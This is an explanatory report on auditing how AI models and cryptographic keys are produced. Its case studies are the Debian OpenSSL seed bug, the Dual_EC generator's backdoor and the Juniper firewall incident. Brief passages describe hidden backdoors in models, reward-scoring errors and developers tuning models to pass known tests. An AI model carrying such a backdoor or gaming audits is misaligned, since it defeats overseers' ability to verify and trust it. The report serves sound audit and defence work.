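# Auditing how AI models were produced when flaws cannot be seen in their outputs

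## Why a finished product may not show a fault in its making

Most outside audits of an AI model examine the finished model. Auditors send it questions and read the answers, and sometimes they study the numbers inside it. An audit of production instead examines the data, code, random numbers and human decisions that went into the model. Such audits are useful because some faults, in AI as in older technologies, belong to a process and not to any one thing it produces, so an inspector may be examining a good item from a badly made series. In this report, the artifact is the thing the inspector receives, whether a key, a program or a trained model, and its generation process is everything that produced it.

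Makers of medicines have worked with this distinction for decades, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first issued guidance on it in 1987. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) starts from the principle that inspecting and testing finished drugs cannot by itself assure their quality. Manufacturers must also gather evidence, from the design stage through commercial production, that the process can consistently deliver a good product. For medical devices, the FDA official Michelle Glembin said that a maker may rely on checking the output if it can inspect or test that output fully (Craven, 2026, in *MedCon*). She said the maker must validate the process if a full test would destroy the product or use it up, or if the available tests do not find the critical defects.

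Suppose a lock factory has a machine that should choose each key's pattern from a million possibilities, but the machine is stuck on 100 of them. Every key it cuts has the right depth and metal and opens its own lock. An inspector who measures a key finds nothing wrong with it, because the fault is in how the machine chooses patterns. A thief who learns of the fault needs only 100 keys to open every lock the factory ever sold.

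Collecting more keys makes the stuck machine easier to detect. Among 13 of its keys, the chance that at least two match is about 56 percent, while a sound machine would almost never produce a match in a sample that small. But suppose the machine instead uses a fixed rule to turn the serial number stamped on each lock into the shape of its key. No two keys match, however many the inspector collects, and anyone who knows the rule can cut any of them.

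### Keys, seeds and entropy

Digital keys usually come in pairs. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt, or to check a signature that only the private key could have made. In RSA, one of the oldest and most widespread systems of this type, the main part of the public key is a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some trial and error, and the difference in difficulty grows enormously as the numbers get longer. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives a much larger example, a 270-digit challenge number and its two 135-digit prime factors, which Weis found in September 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude. RSA keys in current use typically have more than twice as many digits as that challenge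 number.

Nobody has settled how hard such problems are. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that RSA keys of 2,048 bits (617 digits) and above remained secure. In December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, urged organisations to move faster to newer systems built to withstand quantum computers. Such weaknesses affect keys however well they are made. A fault in key generation is a separate problem that can ruin a key even when the mathematics is sound.

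The owner of an RSA key has to pick its two primes so that nobody else can guess them. An inspector who sees both numbers can confirm that they are prime, that they are long enough and that they multiply to the public number. These checks reveal little about how the owner picked the primes, because primes picked by a predictable method can pass them as well as primes picked at random.

Computers have trouble picking numbers unpredictably because they give the same result each time they follow the same instructions from the same starting point. A random number generator therefore starts from a seed, a value the computer collects from a physical source of chance such as electronic noise or the timing of keystrokes, and computes all its later output from that seed. The same seed always gives the same output, so nothing computed from it, including the primes, can be more unpredictable than the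 seed itself. For this reason, NIST requires a cryptographic seed to have enough entropy for the strength the generator is supposed to provide.

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. A value has n bits of entropy if it is equally likely to be any of 2 to the power n possibilities, which gives the factory's 100 patterns about 6.6 bits. Where some values are likelier than others, cryptographers prefer a stricter measure, min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest value:

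min-entropy = −log₂(probability of the likeliest value)

A generator that returns the same number half the time has only one bit of min-entropy, however many other numbers it can return. *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) uses this measure because it limits an attacker's chance of guessing correctly. With k bits of min-entropy, a single guess succeeds with probability at most 2 to the power −k. The paper gives the example of a 224-bit key with only 20 bits of min-entropy. It looks like any other 224-bit key, but if its possible values are equally likely, there are only about a million of them.

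### What a test of randomness measures

The obvious remedy is to test the generator's output. The best-known set, by Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) at NIST, has 15 tests, each of which typically checks a million bits for one kind of pattern. The simplest counts the ones. A fair source gives 500,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 500, so it would produce a count more than about 1,290 from that average less than one time in a hundred. That probability is the test's P value, and a generator fails if it is too small. Other tests check the lengths of unbroken runs or look for repeating cycles.

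Statistical tests of randomness don't measure whether an outsider could compute the same bits. The binary digits of pi look patternless to such tests, yet anyone can look them up. Saarinen's *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* points out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass all 15 tests even with no secret seed, and hence no security. Some of the sample generators in the NIST document itself also pass despite being insecure. One has an internal state of only 31 bits, and several others output their entire state, so a reader can calculate what comes next. In one of them, the last byte of each block repeats every 16 blocks, and the suite misses this even though a statistical test should catch it.

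Saarinen also expects good physical sources of randomness to fail the tests, because they are often slightly biased. Engineers deal with the bias by running the raw noise through a cryptographic function, which makes the output look uniform whether the noise contained much entropy or little. Saarinen therefore wants evaluators to have the raw noise and a mathematical model of the physical process that produces it. Rukhin and colleagues had cautioned that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator, and in 2022 NIST decided to revise their document to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

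Comparing many keys can reveal a fault that testing one does not, as in the lock factory. Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, surveyed servers across the internet and found that 0.75 percent of TLS certificates, which contain servers' public keys, shared keys with others because the machines had too little entropy. If two different RSA keys share one prime, comparing their public numbers exposes both private keys. Kilgallin and Vasko, in *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, later found a shared prime in 1 of every 172 of the 75 million keys they collected from the internet. The same comparison broke only five keys in a sample of 100 million certificates from public logs. They attributed the difference to connected devices, and CITP's *New research* had likewise traced almost all the weak keys of 2012 to hardware such as routers and firewalls.

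Finding no duplicate keys is weaker evidence of sound key generation than finding duplicates is of a fault. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues considered a central database that would make each device generate new keys until it had a unique one, but rejected it because it would hide the shortage of entropy without fixing it. An attacker who knew a device's starting state could still repeat the procedure and get the same key.

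### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For a given text, those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which number in the billions or more. The weights are set by training, not by hand. The training pipeline is everything involved in that process, from gathering the data to the last round of adjustment.

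Developers first collect and filter the data, often trillions of tokens of text. Their code sets the weights to random starting values and usually also randomizes the order of the data. In pretraining, the longest stage for most models so far, the code takes a batch of text, finds the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average of −log p. Over a very large number of batches, the model learns to predict text well, and in the process it learns a good deal of what the text is about.

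Such a model continues documents. To make it answer questions or carry out tasks, developers usually train it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the reward might depend on whether the program passes its tests. For a conversation, it might come from a model that has learned which answers people prefer. The adjustment depends only on the score, so mistakes in the scoring shape the weights just as the developers' intended lessons do.

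During training, the code saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages, so that a run can resume after a crash. The developer then releases or deploys the final set of weights. That file doesn't contain the list of documents, the reward program or the seed. Someone who has the seed, along with the same code, settings and data in the same order, can try to train the model again and compare the results.

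A badly chosen key works exactly as a good one does, and its only fault is that the choice was predictable. A fault in training differs because it usually does change what the model does with some input, but that input is hard to find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. It also argues that such testing is unreliable against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone who holds a secret can trigger.

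### Tests, testimony and attestation

An inspector can have three kinds of evidence about an artifact: tests of it, testimony from its makers, and attestation of how they made it.

Black-box tests of a model use only its inputs and outputs, while white-box tests can also examine its weights. Casper and colleagues show that white-box access allows much more thorough tests. With either kind, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of the result, but a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

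Testimony includes the documentation, training data, source code and internal evaluation findings that Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. In their comparison, only this access lets an auditor assess the developer's methods and data, and full access to the weights does not replace it. But an auditor who reads a description of the training data still has to trust that this particular model was trained on that data. Testimony is also limited because even honest makers forget. Glembin warned device manufacturers that an inspection may come years after a decision, when the people who made it have left, and told them to write down their reasons at the time.

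An attestation is a signed statement of what went into a process or which program ran, and an outsider can check it. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues designed one for cryptographic keys. A device that needs a key fetches random values from an outside service, the entropy authority, and mixes them with its own. It then sends the authority a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the key incorporates those values and reveals nothing else useful about it. The authority checks the proof and signs the public key. Anyone who later connects to the device can check the signature, and if the authority was honest, the key came from a large pool. Without the proof, no third party could tell whether a weak key resulted from the service supplying poor random values or the device ignoring good ones. On a cheap home router, the procedure took 2.1 times as long as ordinary RSA key generation.

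The guarantee is narrow, as its designers acknowledged. It assumes that no attacker observes the first exchange between device and authority. An attestation also covers only the steps that somebody thought to include, and this one covers only randomness. The authority would therefore sign the result even if a faulty device used a number that is not prime as one of its "primes".

How useful each kind of evidence is depends on the fault. For any given fault, an auditor can ask whether a test of the output could have shown it, what the tester would have needed to know, and what actually revealed it. For the routers of 2012, a test of one key would have shown nothing unusual. Academic researchers found the fault from outside, after the devices had gone on sale, by comparing millions of keys. They needed to know only that repeated keys and shared primes were worth looking for.

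Three failures in cryptography illustrate why a finished product may not show a fault in its making. In the Debian bug, a software change left a random number generator with very few possible seeds. Dual_EC was a standardised random number generator with constants of unexplained origin. In ROCA, certified chips chose their primes by a flawed method.

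## The Debian random number bug, 2006 to 2008

Between September 2006 and May 2008, computers running Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, generated keys that an outsider could list in advance. Ubuntu and other systems built on Debian did too. The cause was a small edit to Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a library that many servers use to generate keys and encrypt traffic. A maintainer made the edit to stop a debugging tool from issuing warnings.

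### Two identical lines of code

OpenSSL's random number generator computes its output from a pool of data. According to *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009), a program calls RAND_add to put unpredictable data into the pool and RAND_bytes to get random numbers out. RAND_bytes also mixes in the process ID, the number the operating system uses to identify a running program, so that two copies of a program don't produce the same numbers.

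Before RAND_bytes wrote its output to memory, it mixed the existing contents of that memory into the pool. Reading memory before anything has been written to it is usually a mistake, so Valgrind, a tool that monitors a program as it runs, reported it. The line of code responsible looked just like a line in RAND_add, but LWN, a Linux news site, noted that the two have very different effects. RAND_bytes could do without the line, and OpenSSL's developers already had a switch that disabled it for a similar tool, but the line in RAND_add mixed all the real entropy into the pool.

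Debian removed both lines. From then on, RAND_add mixed in the length of the data it received but not the data itself. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) points out that the function still raised its running estimate of the entropy in the pool. As a result, OpenSSL's check for an entropy shortage did not detect the problem.

The maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, had first asked the OpenSSL developers' mailing list for advice. In a message on 1 May 2006, he quoted the two lines, said he had no idea what effect removing them would really have, and asked what people thought. Accounts differ on how OpenSSL responded. In the mailing-list post *The perils of security tools*, ASK guessed that nobody at OpenSSL had bothered to check which code Roeckx meant. Cox reproduces a reply sent from an openssl.org address three hours and twenty minutes after the question: "If it helps with debugging,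 I'm in favor of removing them." Andres P (2010) identifies the sender as the OpenSSL developer Ulf Möller. Someone outside the project also replied in favour.

So a developer did answer, although Cox thinks probably without looking at the code. It is less clear what the developer was approving. A reader objected that helping with debugging is not the same as changing the version everyone uses, and Cox conceded that the exchange could be read as concerning temporary changes. Roeckx's message gave line numbers but not function names, and Cox found no sign that Debian later offered OpenSSL the finished patch. Debian closed the original request, *Bug#363516* (2006), on 14 May.

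### Fifteen bits of entropy

The process ID was now almost the only thing about a new key that an attacker could not know beforehand. In Debian's own account, usable process IDs ran from 1 to 32,767, and each gave one fixed stream of random numbers. The stream also depended on how the machine stores numbers in memory, which divides the affected computers into three types:

(2¹⁵ − 1) × 3 = 32,767 × 3 = 98,301

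The bug left 15 bits of entropy if the attacker knows the type of machine, and 16.6 bits if not. Yilek and colleagues counted 294,912 possible keys of each size, or 18.2 bits. They found that the command for making keys also behaved differently depending on the version of OpenSSL and on whether the user had a saved file of random data, though the bug made the file's contents irrelevant.

The owners of these keys had asked for 1,024 or 2,048 bits, which is the length of the public number, but an attacker did not need to factor that number. The attacker could generate every possible key of a given size in hours to days, then look up any weak public key in the list. Without the edit, OpenSSL on Linux starts from 256 bits of the operating system's random data, according to Heninger and colleagues. The edit therefore cut the number of possible starting points from as many as 2 to the power 256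 to about 2 to the power 15.

### Why one key looked normal

Each weak key worked and was made from primes of the correct length. The numbers used to generate it also looked random, because the generator's cryptographic hash function hid the lack of entropy. Cox wrote that the broken generator would have passed any single-process randomness test he could imagine. But two people who each ran it could get the same numbers.

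Even restarting the program a few hundred times on one machine might not have revealed the bug. Debian's kernel assigns process IDs in sequence, so none repeats until the count passes 32,767 and starts over. Cox argued that the process ID, which OpenSSL included as a precaution, hid the bug. Without it, every computer would have produced identical keys, and somebody would probably have noticed before Debian put the code into a stable release.

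Weak keys from different machines can repeat. If all process IDs are equally likely, 214 weak keys of one size from one type of machine give a better than even chance that two match, and 500 keys raise it to 98 percent. But Yilek and colleagues found weak keys on only about 1.5 percent of the servers they surveyed, so a collector would have needed at least 15,000 servers or so to gather those 214.

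A match does not prove a fault either, because companies often install one key on many machines on purpose. In an internet-wide scan in October 2011, Heninger and colleagues found that 61 percent of TLS hosts had the same key as some other host, and they attributed the match to a vulnerability in only about a tenth of these hosts.

### Discovery in public code

Luciano Bello found the bug by accident. In a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article, Bello said he had needed many prime numbers. When someone asked whether the same primes came up every time, he answered "not every time". Debian published its security advisory on 13 May 2008.

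At least two other people had come across the problem before then. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a first-person account of finding it nearly a year earlier and not reporting it. *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024), by a former employee of the hosting company Engine Yard, describes a similar encounter in March 2008. Its author advises that noticing something odd can be a powerful way to find threats, but only for people with time to pursue it.

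The modified source code, the bug report and the mailing-list exchange were all public during the roughly twenty months between the first weak keys and the advisory, but nobody had the job of reviewing the change. Cox thought an OpenSSL developer who saw the old and new files side by side would probably have caught the mistake, and was surprised that Debian employed no engineer to vet changes to security-critical code. A production record would have listed the patch, but someone would still have had to understand it.

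Public code was more useful once people knew there was a bug to look for. Yilek and colleagues had the source, so they could rebuild the broken generator and list the keys it made. It is unclear whether a closed product would have hidden such a bug for longer. One programmer who commented on Cox's article had seen inexperienced staff take over old software at companies, occasionally with disastrous results, and said such accidents are far less visible than those in open source.

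### Replacing the keys

After the advisory, inspectors could test a single key by comparing it with known weak keys. Debian distributed lists of these keys and tools to check against them. Its updated login software replaced a server's weak keys automatically and rejected users' weak keys where it could. The tools could miss keys of unusual sizes or from less common machines, so Debian advised anyone in doubt to make a new key.

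The bug also compromised some keys that had been generated properly. DSA, an alternative to RSA for signatures, needs a fresh secret random number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can compute the private key. Debian therefore warned that a DSA key generated on an unaffected machine was unsafe if its owner had used it even once on an affected one.

Installing the corrected software did not repair existing keys. Yilek and colleagues measured how long server owners took to replace theirs, using a list of 59,100 server addresses that users of the University of California, San Diego network had contacted over 56 days. From 17 May 2008, four days after the advisory, they connected to each address about once a day for 173 days. Of the 51,838 servers that answered at least once, 751 presented a weak key at some point. By the last day, 507 of these had a sound key, 38 had stopped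 responding and 206 were still vulnerable (27 percent, though the paper gives 30). When each certificate is counted once, however many machines shared it, owners had fixed only 241 of 473.

Earlier studies of serious software flaws had found a burst of repairs within weeks and then almost none. Here owners kept replacing keys for the whole six months. A new key usually meant getting a new certificate, and many owners seem to have waited until the old one expired. They also had less reason to hurry because few browsers checked whether a certificate had been revoked, so an impostor could keep using the old one after it was replaced. Certificate authorities sometimes renewed certificates for weak keys.

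Server owners across the internet probably replaced weak keys even more slowly than those in the survey, which covered servers that people used. Owners of self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for, were significantly slower to replace weak keys. These certificates made up only 2 percent of those in the survey, compared with 44 percent in a random scan by the same researchers.

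### Weak keys still in use

Heninger and colleagues found Debian weak keys on 4,147 TLS hosts in their October 2011 scan. Between February and April 2012, they found them on 53,141 hosts running SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, or 0.52 percent of the total. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives 31,111 for 2013, or 0.34 percent of SSH hosts with RSA keys. When Debian's developers discussed the 2012 figure, one suggested that some of these machines had been set up with a vulnerable version of Debian and had since moved to a system without the checking tools (*Re: Considering dropping ssh-vulnkey from openssh-client*, 2013).

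More recent surveys found far fewer weak keys, but they cover different groups of keys, so their results don't form a single trend. *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* (Lenski, 2025) collected about 20 million keys during 2024 and found Debian weak keys on 12 SSH servers and 14 TLS servers. Two of the SSH servers each had a pair of weak keys made under consecutive process IDs.

The problem was worse in email. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Böck (2024) checked 355,055 published keys that mail servers use to sign messages and found that 855 (0.24 percent) were weak. These included only 22 distinct keys, and 777 of the 855 were copies of the same one. Most of those copies pointed to a single email company. Böck suspects that firms set up this kind of signing when its standard appeared in 2007, while the bug was active, and never changed their keys.

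The latest count of Debian weak keys is from January 2025, in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 17 million distinct keys that programmers use to log in to the code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad. About 113 of the RSA keys were Debian weak keys, down from about 129 in June 2023. All three sites still accepted a weak RSA key that the researchers uploaded as a test. *DNSSEC scans for insecure keys* (Böck, February 2026) reported that compromised keys were not common among those protecting internet domain names, but gave no separate figure for Debian.

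### Keys that share a prime

A list of Debian's weak keys is no help against a fault that nobody has identified yet. Heninger and colleagues looked for such faults by comparing keys. For example, the small public numbers 3,233 (53 × 61) and 3,763 (53 × 71) are different, and neither looks wrong. But the schoolbook method for finding a greatest common divisor gives 53 after three divisions, and dividing each number by 53 reveals its other prime.

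One such comparison of real 1,024-bit keys took about 15 microseconds. At the time, nobody was publicly known to have factored a well-made key of that length. The researchers used a method that handles all the pairs together to compare 11.2 million distinct RSA keys in 1.3 hours for about $5. They obtained the private keys of 64,081 TLS hosts (0.50 percent) and 2,459 SSH hosts.

The routers and similar devices behind nearly all these keys typically generate them when first switched on. The researchers set up a Linux computer to imitate such a device and started it 1,000 times. The system's random output was the same every time at the point when it would normally launch its SSH server. Two devices in that state can generate the same first prime, then different second primes if their clocks tick over at slightly different moments. Their public keys then differ, so a search for duplicates misses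 them. Hastings, Fried and Heninger report in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* that Linux developers later patched the flaw.

IBM's remote management cards could generate only 36 different keys, because they drew both primes from a set of nine. The scan found 576 of these devices, so many of them shared a key.

The comparison can expose a key only if it shares a prime with another key in the collection. Among 46,993 Juniper network security devices, it revealed the private keys of 12,688, or 27 percent. For another model, it revealed 2 of 10,932. Heninger and colleagues advised treating every device of an affected model as potentially vulnerable, including the thousands whose keys the comparison had not exposed.

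## The Dual_EC generator and its unexplained constants, 2006 to 2015

Once Debian announced its bug, anyone could list the weak keys. In 1996, ten years before that bug appeared, Adam Young and Moti Yung described a kind of fault that only its maker can exploit. The US government was then promoting encryption chips with a built-in way for officials to recover users' keys, and Young and Yung asked what else a manufacturer could hide in a device that its users cannot examine. They showed that the device could encrypt a user's secret key with a public key stored inside it and leak the result through its ordinary output. Someone who took the device apart would find the public key, but would still need the manufacturer's private key to read the leaked secret.

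Young and Yung built a working attack of this kind for RSA key generation. In *Cliptography* (2015), Russell, Tang and colleagues credit them with introducing kleptography, the study of such attacks, and point out that an attack can succeed even when the output is indistinguishable from an honest device's.

### Two points on a curve

Dual_EC, short for Dual Elliptic Curve, is a random number generator that can contain a backdoor of this kind. NIST standardised it in June 2006 as one of four recommended generators.

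In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a huge but finite set of points, each a pair of numbers that satisfies a certain equation. A rule for adding points lets us multiply a point P by a whole number n, which means adding n copies of P. A shortcut lets computers do this quickly even when n is 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find n from P and nP, and many widely used signature systems depend on that difficulty.

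Dual_EC keeps a secret number s, its internal state, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, which NIST printed in the standard. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the basic step as follows, where x means the first coordinate of a point:

new state: s₁ = x(s₀P)

output: r₁ = x(s₁Q), without its first 16 bits

*On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, by the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson, pointed out that the two points are always related by P = dQ for some number d. Anyone who knows d can work out the generator's internal state from about 30 bytes of output and then predict its later output. Attackers can often get that much output, because many protocols send some random numbers openly. Anyone who doesn't know d would have to work it out from P and Q.

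Whether anyone knows d depends on how the designer chose Q. A designer who multiplies P by a secret number to get Q can easily calculate d. Alternatively, the designer can put a public phrase through a hash function and use the result as a coordinate of Q. Then nobody knows d, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check how Q was chosen. Both methods give ordinary points, so an inspector who has only P and Q cannot tell which one the designer used. Testing the generator's output doesn't help either. Debian's generator had too few possible seeds, but Dual_EC can start from a seed with enough entropy and still be predictable to a party that knows d.

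### How Dual_EC became a standard

NIST developed the standard with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, which supplied Dual_EC. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) acknowledged that NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and had relied on the NSA for it. John Kelsey was one of the standard's two named authors, both from NIST. In an internal draft, he had written "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside a passage on Dual_EC's security and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

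In October 2004, Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Whoever held that private key could use the backdoor. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues explain that the other method would have made it much harder for the designers to know the private key. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then."

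Other people saw the danger within months. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the backdoor, and ways to use or avoid it, in a January 2005 patent application. Niels Ferguson reported it that year to the banking-standards group preparing a parallel standard. The group discussed the problem, but Kelsey writes in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that it "didn't seem like a real threat". The NSA said that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

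NIST could have replaced Q with a point that anyone could check, but instead it added an appendix on how users could generate their own points. It advised users not to do so, and its rules allowed federal certification only with the original points. Kelsey said in December 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever used the option to generate verifiably random points.

### The bias and the 2007 warning

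Outside researchers first published a different flaw, a bias in the generator's output. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the bias was larger than Johnson's presentation had indicated. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko strengthened the result in May and called the generator insecure. The bias arises because the generator discards too few bits of each output. Kelsey later described it as a theoretical weakness, but one that violated NIST's own requirements. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without correcting the bias.

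A statistical test can detect this bias, but the result is the same whether or not anyone knows d. Still, Bernstein and colleagues note that discarding many more bits to fix the bias would also have closed the backdoor.

Shumow and Ferguson gave their warning in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They had replaced Q with a point of their own, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state. They said that its security depended on a single mathematical problem, and that they did not know whether the generator's designer already had the answer. They also said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally putting in a backdoor.

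Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor" and advised against using Dual_EC at all. NIST answered in a letter that it was keeping the generator because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. No test of Dual_EC could have produced such evidence, which had to come from someone who knew the numbers or how the NSA had chosen the points.

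Certicom's patent application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard. It explained the backdoor clearly but went generally unnoticed until December 2013.

### The 2013 disclosures

By the end of 2007, most academic cryptographers thought Dual_EC had no future. On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The Times wrote that classified NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 standard. It did not name Dual_EC, but it said two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007.

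NIST's list of validated products showed that dozens of commercial software libraries included the supposedly unused generator. It was the default in BSAFE, a library that RSA Security sold to other software makers. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) recorded that RSA warned developers against that default two weeks after the news reports. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the preferred or default method in BSAFE. *The strange story of “Extended Random”* calls RSA's response an unclear denial, and adds that RSA could have chosen a generator from a NIST standard innocently. Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020) reported that RSA lost credibility and customers.

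NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC in September 2013. The following April, it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the formal removal in a NIST bulletin.

Kelsey blamed several things for the original decision, including editors who ignored or played down outside comments. It was also hard to establish what had happened, because authors had managed documents in their own ways and old drafts, meeting minutes and internal analyses were often difficult to find.

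### Evidence that the NSA knew the secret number

Shumow and Ferguson proved that anyone who knows d can predict the generator. In 2014, Bernstein and other researchers tested this on real software by putting their own points into four software libraries and recovering the keys of TLS connections. On a cluster of 16 processors, recovery took at most about two seconds for one version of BSAFE and about three hours for the hardest case with Microsoft's library. Before they could attack the certified version of OpenSSL, they had to fix a bug that the certification process had missed, which made the library's self-test fail whenever a user selected Dual_EC.

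These experiments show that a backdoor was practical, but they cannot show that the NSA knew d for the points in the standard. Nobody has publicly produced that number. The most direct evidence that the NSA knew it is in the leaked memos. According to the Times, the NSA wrote the standard, pushed it on the international standards body ISO, and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". ISO's records fit this account. In 2003, the United States was the only country to object to ISO's entire draft on random number generation. It offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC with the same P and Q, and ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005.

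Two technical changes also favoured anyone who knew d. In the 2006 version, a program could mix extra data into the generator, which often stopped the backdoor from working. NIST's March 2007 revision made the backdoor work again. The official reason for the revision was to protect earlier output if someone stole the internal state, but Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have done that better. In 2008, an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal for TLS connections to send more random data openly, which would have cut the computation needed to use the backdoor by a factor of about 65,000 in a typical case. The stated reason was a need for "cryptographic parity", a phrase that Bernstein and colleagues found unclear. The proposal never became a standard, but BSAFE included it as an option.

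The NSA's account comes mainly from Richard George, who was technical director of its information assurance branch until 2011. George said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had been happy for others to use their own parameters. He also said that nobody had yet generated their own parameters and shown that the attack worked in real life. The researchers had posted exactly such results a month earlier. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the certification rule or on its instruction to Johnson. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* points out that George never directly denied the backdoor, and that nobody can prove how the agency made its choice while the details are classified.

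The NSA therefore probably knew d, though this has not been proved. All the evidence comes from documents and people's actions, because P and Q would look the same whether or not it did. The agency could prove that it knows d by publishing it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't. As Kelsey pointed out, designers can choose the points in a way that lets them prove they know no backdoor, but they must do so at the start. The seeds of the NIST curves, a separate set of constants, raised similar suspicions.

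### The Juniper firewalls

On 17 December 2015, the US network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. These devices also provide virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic as it crosses the internet. Juniper gave few details about the code, which allowed a knowledgeable attacker to log in as an administrator and, separately, to decrypt VPN traffic.

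Outside researchers compared the repaired software with the version it replaced. According to Wong's *Juniper's backdoor*, they noticed changed numbers next to the constants of a NIST curve, then realised that the numbers belonged to Dual_EC. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, then examined dozens of ScreenOS versions from nearly a decade and found that someone had replaced Q in 2012.

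The intruder had also changed the stored answer that ScreenOS used to check its generator's output. Without this change, the check would have failed with the new Q. Such a check can show that the program calculates correctly with a given Q, but not where that Q came from.

ScreenOS had used Dual_EC since 2008 with Juniper's own Q instead of the one in the standard. Until an intruder replaced that Q in 2012, anyone who knew its secret number could have decrypted some of the VPN traffic. It is unclear whether anyone knew the number, because Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q. After the change, only someone who knew the number for the new Q, presumably the intruder, could decrypt the traffic. Juniper distributed the intruder's Q in its official releases for more than three years.

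In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS should not be vulnerable because it used points Juniper had generated itself and passed Dual_EC's output through a second generator, X9.31, before using it. But by then ScreenOS contained the intruder's Q instead of Juniper's own. The X9.31 step would have stopped the known attacks if it had worked, according to Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*.

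ScreenOS skipped X9.31 because of a programming error. It was supposed to run X9.31 in a loop that produced eight bytes at a time and stopped when it had 32. But the code that ran Dual_EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop ended before X9.31 ran. The raw output of Dual_EC was still in the memory from which the rest of ScreenOS read random numbers, so ScreenOS used that output instead.

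Several experienced researchers who knew that this code probably contained a bug missed the error until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS as using X9.31 without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that the laboratory might have caught the problem by tracking which parts of the program ran.

X9.31 had worked properly in the previous version, ScreenOS 6.1. Juniper introduced both Dual_EC and the counter error in version 6.2, in October 2008. In the same release, it lengthened the random number that a firewall sends openly when it sets up a VPN connection from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker who knows the secret number needs at least 26 bytes, so 20 would have been too few. The researchers knew of no cryptographic advantage in using more than 20 bytes. They considered these changes more consequential than the intruder's edit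 and, as far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers had made them.

To confirm the weakness, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q whose secret number they knew. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic. No test of the output would have warned a customer, because the numbers generated with the intruder's Q appear to have been indistinguishable from those of earlier versions. Juniper told customers that there was no way to detect whether anyone had exploited the weakness.

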